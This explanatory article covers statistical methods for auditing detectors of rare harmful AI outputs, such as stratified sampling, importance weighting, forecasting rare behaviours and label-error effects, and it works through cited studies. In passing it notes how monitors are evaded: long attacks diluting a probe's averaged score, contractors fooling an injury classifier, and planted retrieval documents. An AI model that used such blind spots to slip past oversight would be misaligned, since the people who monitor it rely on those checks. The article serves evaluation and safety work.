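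The correction also fails if an evaluation leaves out false alarms. Kumar and Sahaym report that 12 of the 21 evaluations in their survey of defences against planted documents gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Their detailed list has only ten clear cases, so the figure of 12 depends on how they counted three borderline ones, including a defence that isn't a detector. Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

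A filter that screens the documents a chatbot retrieves can remove every planted one if it also removes enough harmless ones. The filters that Kumar and Sahaym tested themselves included two whose original evaluations gave no false-positive rate. The first stage of one, TrustRAG, removed 24% of harmless documents. The other, which looks for contradictions between documents, removed 42%.

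## Sampling methods that estimate what a detector misses

Suppose the chatbot company's detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million and flags about 1% of all conversations. The other five are among the 990,000 it doesn't flag. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, which takes about 167 hours at a minute each, there is a 95% chance that they find none of the five. If they find none, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 300 misses, so they can't rule out a true-positive rate as low as 24%, even though the real rate is 95%.

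To show that the rate is at least 90%, the company would have to rule out that the detector missed more than ten harmful conversations. Reviewers would need to read about 236,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones. If the detector had missed five, they would get that result only about one time in four.

### Reading more where misses are likely

An audit can be more efficient if the harmful conversations that a detector misses tend to score just below the threshold. In stratified sampling, the company takes four steps:

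1. It divides the unflagged conversations into bands by score.
2. It picks conversations at random within each band, taking a larger share from the higher bands.
3. It gives each harmful conversation that reviewers find a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.
4. It adds up the weights to estimate the total number of misses.

Here is an example with the same 10,000 labels:

| Score band | Conversations | Labelled | Chance of selection | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
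|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The company estimates four misses, which gives a true-positive rate of 95 out of 99, or 96%. The weights make this method correct on average, however poor the detector's scores are. For example, a harmful conversation in the middle band has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected and counts as 20 if selected, so on average it counts once.

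Now suppose that reviewers also find one harmful conversation in the lowest band. It counts as 900, so the estimate of misses jumps from 4 to 904, and the estimated true-positive rate drops from 96% to 9.5%. If that band really contains only one harmful conversation, the sample will include it in one audit out of 900, and the estimate of misses will then be far too high. In the other 899 audits, the estimate will be slightly too low.

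Each real miss with weight *w* adds about *w* − 1 to the variance of the estimate. In the purely random check, all five misses have a weight of 99, so the standard error is the square root of 5 × 98, or about 22 misses. With the bands in the table, the standard error is only about 5 if four of the misses are just below the threshold and one is in the middle band. But if one of the five is in the lowest band, it is about 30, which is worse than in the random check. Finding no misses among 1,000 labeled cases in the lowest band is also weak evidence that the band has none, because that result is consistent with 2,700 misses there.

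For a fixed number of labels, the standard error is smallest when the number of labels in each band is proportional to the square root of the product of the band's conversations and misses. If the company expects three misses in the top band and one in each of the others, it should put 68% of its labels in the lowest band. The standard error would then be about 14 misses, which is better than 22 but still far too large for measuring five misses.

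The company can also form bands from information other than the score. The long attacks that Kramár and colleagues tested would fall in the lowest band of a probe that averages its token scores, because the surrounding code lowers the average. A separate band for very long conversations would give reviewers a much better chance of finding these attacks.

### Weighting a model's own answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. A model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but complied at least once with 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

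To avoid collecting so many answers, they sampled from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, so an answer that the modification made 100 times as likely counted as one hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

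As in the lowest band, a harmful answer can get a very large weight here. This happens when the modified model rarely gives a kind of answer that the original gives more often. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model into the modified one.

The method requires the exact probability of each answer, which a company can calculate for its own model but not for its users' messages. The method could therefore estimate how often a given request leads to a harmful answer that the detector misses, but not how often people make such requests. Rewording a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is of little use for another.

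### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a detector that would almost never miss (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and the detector was meant to reject any continuation that injured a character. False alarms did little harm because the model could write another sentence, so the team set the threshold very low, at a score of about 0.002, and accepted a false-positive rate of around 25%.

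To measure misses, contractors labelled 100,033 random passages. Each passage got two labels, and a third if those disagreed. The original detector missed two of the 2,447 passages that contained an injury. It accepted about 73,000 passages, so roughly 2.8 in 100,000 of those contained an injury. An early version of the paper estimates a similar failure rate for the filtered story generator, 3.0 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.0.

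That interval is too narrow for an estimate based on two misses. Its limits match those obtained by assuming that the number of misses follows a bell curve, which gives two plus or minus 2.8, cut off at zero. But the distribution of such a small count is lopsided, and the true miss rate can't be zero if the detector missed two passages. A standard method for small counts gives about 0.4 to 11 in 100,000. Neither interval allows for labelling errors, although mislabelling one in 36,000 accepted harmless passages would create two apparent misses.

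The team then retrained the detector on passages people had written to get past it. Contractors using a software tool needed 13 minutes to fool the original detector and 26 minutes to fool the final one. On ordinary stories, each of the four versions missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, which is too few to tell whether the training helped. The failure rate was already low before this training because of the low threshold.

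In September 2022, the team published a reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). It concluded that the project had made much less progress than they had hoped and that their original announcement had been too positive. The detector's failure rate on ordinary stories was near 3 in 100,000, but a paid contractor could still fool it in under half an hour.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

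A test with no failures can still provide information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that uses this information. The method estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

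Let *p* be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*, *p* follows a power law:

−log *p* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

The constants *C* and *k* come from a straight line fitted to the ten riskiest test queries, after taking logarithms again. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds:

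| Queries | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000 others.

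The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

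Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword. In that test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. The same language model wrote both sets of queries, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements at shallow depths. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly that shallow measurements wouldn't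 reveal.

The chatbot company could apply the method to its detector by counting only harmful answers that the detector misses. This might warn the company about requests that occasionally succeed, but it would not warn about a kind of request that nobody included in the test.

### Second detectors, user reports and planted cases

A company can also run a second detector on the same traffic and have reviewers check the conversations it flags. If reviewers confirm that 50 of these are harmful, and the main detector also flagged 40 of those 50, the main detector's estimated true-positive rate is 80%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

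The estimate is right only if the main detector does equally well on the conversations that the second detector catches and on those that it misses. Usually both detectors catch blatant cases more easily. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful conversations are blatant and 40 are subtle, and each detector catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each catches 58 conversations, 49 of which the other also catches. The company would estimate a true-positive rate of 84% when the real rate is 58%, and would think it had missed 11 conversations when it had missed 42. Two detectors trained on the same data would probably overlap even more.

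*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, doesn't use duplicate records to estimate how many events it missed. A search of 17 types of source found 602 candidate records, and merging 115 duplicates left 487. The paper warns that the duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and aren't random samples.

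User reports cost little to collect and can reveal kinds of harm that the company never considered. But people report what upsets them. A user whom the chatbot insulted may complain, while one who asked for help with a poison and got it has good reason not to. The company can therefore learn from reports that the detector missed some cases, but a true-positive rate calculated from the reports would be too high, because of the same verification bias as in the police data on gunshots. The number of reports can also rise after news coverage or a change to the report button, even if the detector hasn't gotten worse.

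The company can plant a known number of harmful conversations in its own traffic and count how many the detector flags. This tests the whole system, so it can also reveal software faults that stop some conversations from reaching the detector. But the planted conversations are staged, so they have the same weakness as instructed lies and laboratory falls.

### When labelling errors outnumber misses

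All of these methods depend on reviewers correctly judging which conversations are harmful. In the random check of 10,000 unflagged conversations, reviewers who mistake 1% of harmless conversations for harmful would report about 100 misses. Scaled up to all 990,000 unflagged conversations, that gives an estimated 9,900 misses and an estimated true-positive rate of 1%. A single mistake in the 10,000 would add 99 misses and lower the estimated rate to 49%. In the stratified audit, one mistake in the lowest band would add 900 misses.

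Specialists can correct most of these errors by rereading only the conversations that reviewers marked as harmful, which takes less than two hours per 100 conversations. They would still miss the harmful conversations that reviewers marked as harmless. To estimate how many harmful conversations reviewers overlook, the company can plant known examples in the review queue, though reviewers will probably recognise these more easily than subtle real ones.

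A language model is cheap enough to label all 990,000 unflagged conversations. If it recognises 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will mark about 994, of which four are real misses. That count is far too high to use as an estimate of the misses, but people could read all 994 conversations in under 17 hours and find four of the five harmful ones. The random check took ten times as long and would probably have found none. However, the model may overlook the same cases as the detector.

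Angell and colleagues also relied on model labels, using a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. If the judge wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, even a perfectly safe model would appear to produce a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts for 63% of requests. The judge's error rate on answers from Olmo 3 7B must have been lower, at most about 2 in 100,000, because it labeled any of that model's answers harmful for only 17.9% of requests. The rate could be higher for models that word their refusals differently.

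### Hard positives and case-by-case review

In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) advise on how to test such detectors, based on three studies from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. One study used rules to find reports that involve pregnancy, another looked for duplicate reports, and the third used a language model to remove people's names. They warn that a test set can make a detector look too good by containing an unrealistic share of positives or by leaving out difficult positives.

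Avoiding both problems with a single test set is hard. A random sample has a realistic share of positives, but it may contain only a handful, few of them difficult. The chatbot company could keep a random sample for estimating error rates and a separate collection of difficult harmful conversations for finding weaknesses. It shouldn't combine the two unless it knows each conversation's chance of selection, which it needs to weight the conversations correctly.

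Noren and colleagues also recommend examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics. This suits rare events because there are few enough misses for someone to read them all. If the company finds four misses, it can't estimate its true-positive rate precisely, but it may notice that all four are in Portuguese or contain forty pages of pasted text, and can then search for similar conversations. Reading the misses also makes it easy to spot labels that look wrong. The company should check the labels of some correct decisions too, because correcting only the labels that count against the detector will make the results look better than they should.

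### Ranks and probabilities in a heart-rhythm detector

An audit at one site may not apply at another if the detector's scores mean different things there. Nathael Altman (2026) studied this with heart recordings in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms and leaves a faint pattern on a recording. Altman combined a German and a Chinese collection. Of the 66,951 recordings, 142 showed the pattern, or one positive for every 471 negatives.

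One detector had an AUROC of 0.994 within a single collection and 0.963 when Altman trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. It still ranked the recordings well, but its scores were on a different scale. The score that 1% of recordings exceeded was 0.0336 in the German collection, 2.7 times the 0.0125 in the Chinese one. The pattern was also twice as common in the German collection. For both reasons, probabilities calculated from scores using German data would be wrong for the Chinese recordings.

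Altman therefore argues for reporting a rank, meaning the percentage of recordings in a reference set that scored lower. The final system averages the ranks from two detectors, so that neither dominates because of its scale. However, its reference set is fixed, so if every raw score is lower at a new hospital, the ranks will be lower too, and a fixed threshold will flag fewer recordings. To correct for the change in scale, the hospital would have to rank its recordings against each other, which requires no labels. But a threshold at the 99th percentile would then have the same weakness as any fixed flag rate, because it would flag 1% of recordings at every hospital regardless of how common the condition was there.

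For audits, a company could also define its score bands by rank at each site, so that each band contains a known share of local traffic.

On recordings Altman had set aside until the end, the system raised three false alarms among 6,699 negatives and caught eight of 14 positives. The true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 82%. Altman then ran the system on 10,344 recordings from a third collection, from Georgia in the United States. Only nine recordings, none labelled with the condition, reached the two highest levels of suspicion. This is good evidence that false alarms would be rare at a new site. The true-positive rate there remains unknown because the collection contained only two labelled positives. The system gave one a moderate score and put the other in its lowest level.

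The labels are also uncertain. No human reader had confirmed 44 of the 57 German positives used for development, and the collection's codes linked some apparent false alarms to the same kind of extra pathway.

Altman suggests using the system to find more cases for a larger collection by having doctors check the highest-ranked recordings first. The cases the system missed tended to show less of the widening in the heartbeat trace that is typical of the condition. If doctors checked only the highest-ranked recordings, the new collection would contain few such cases, and a detector tested on it would appear to miss fewer cases than it does.
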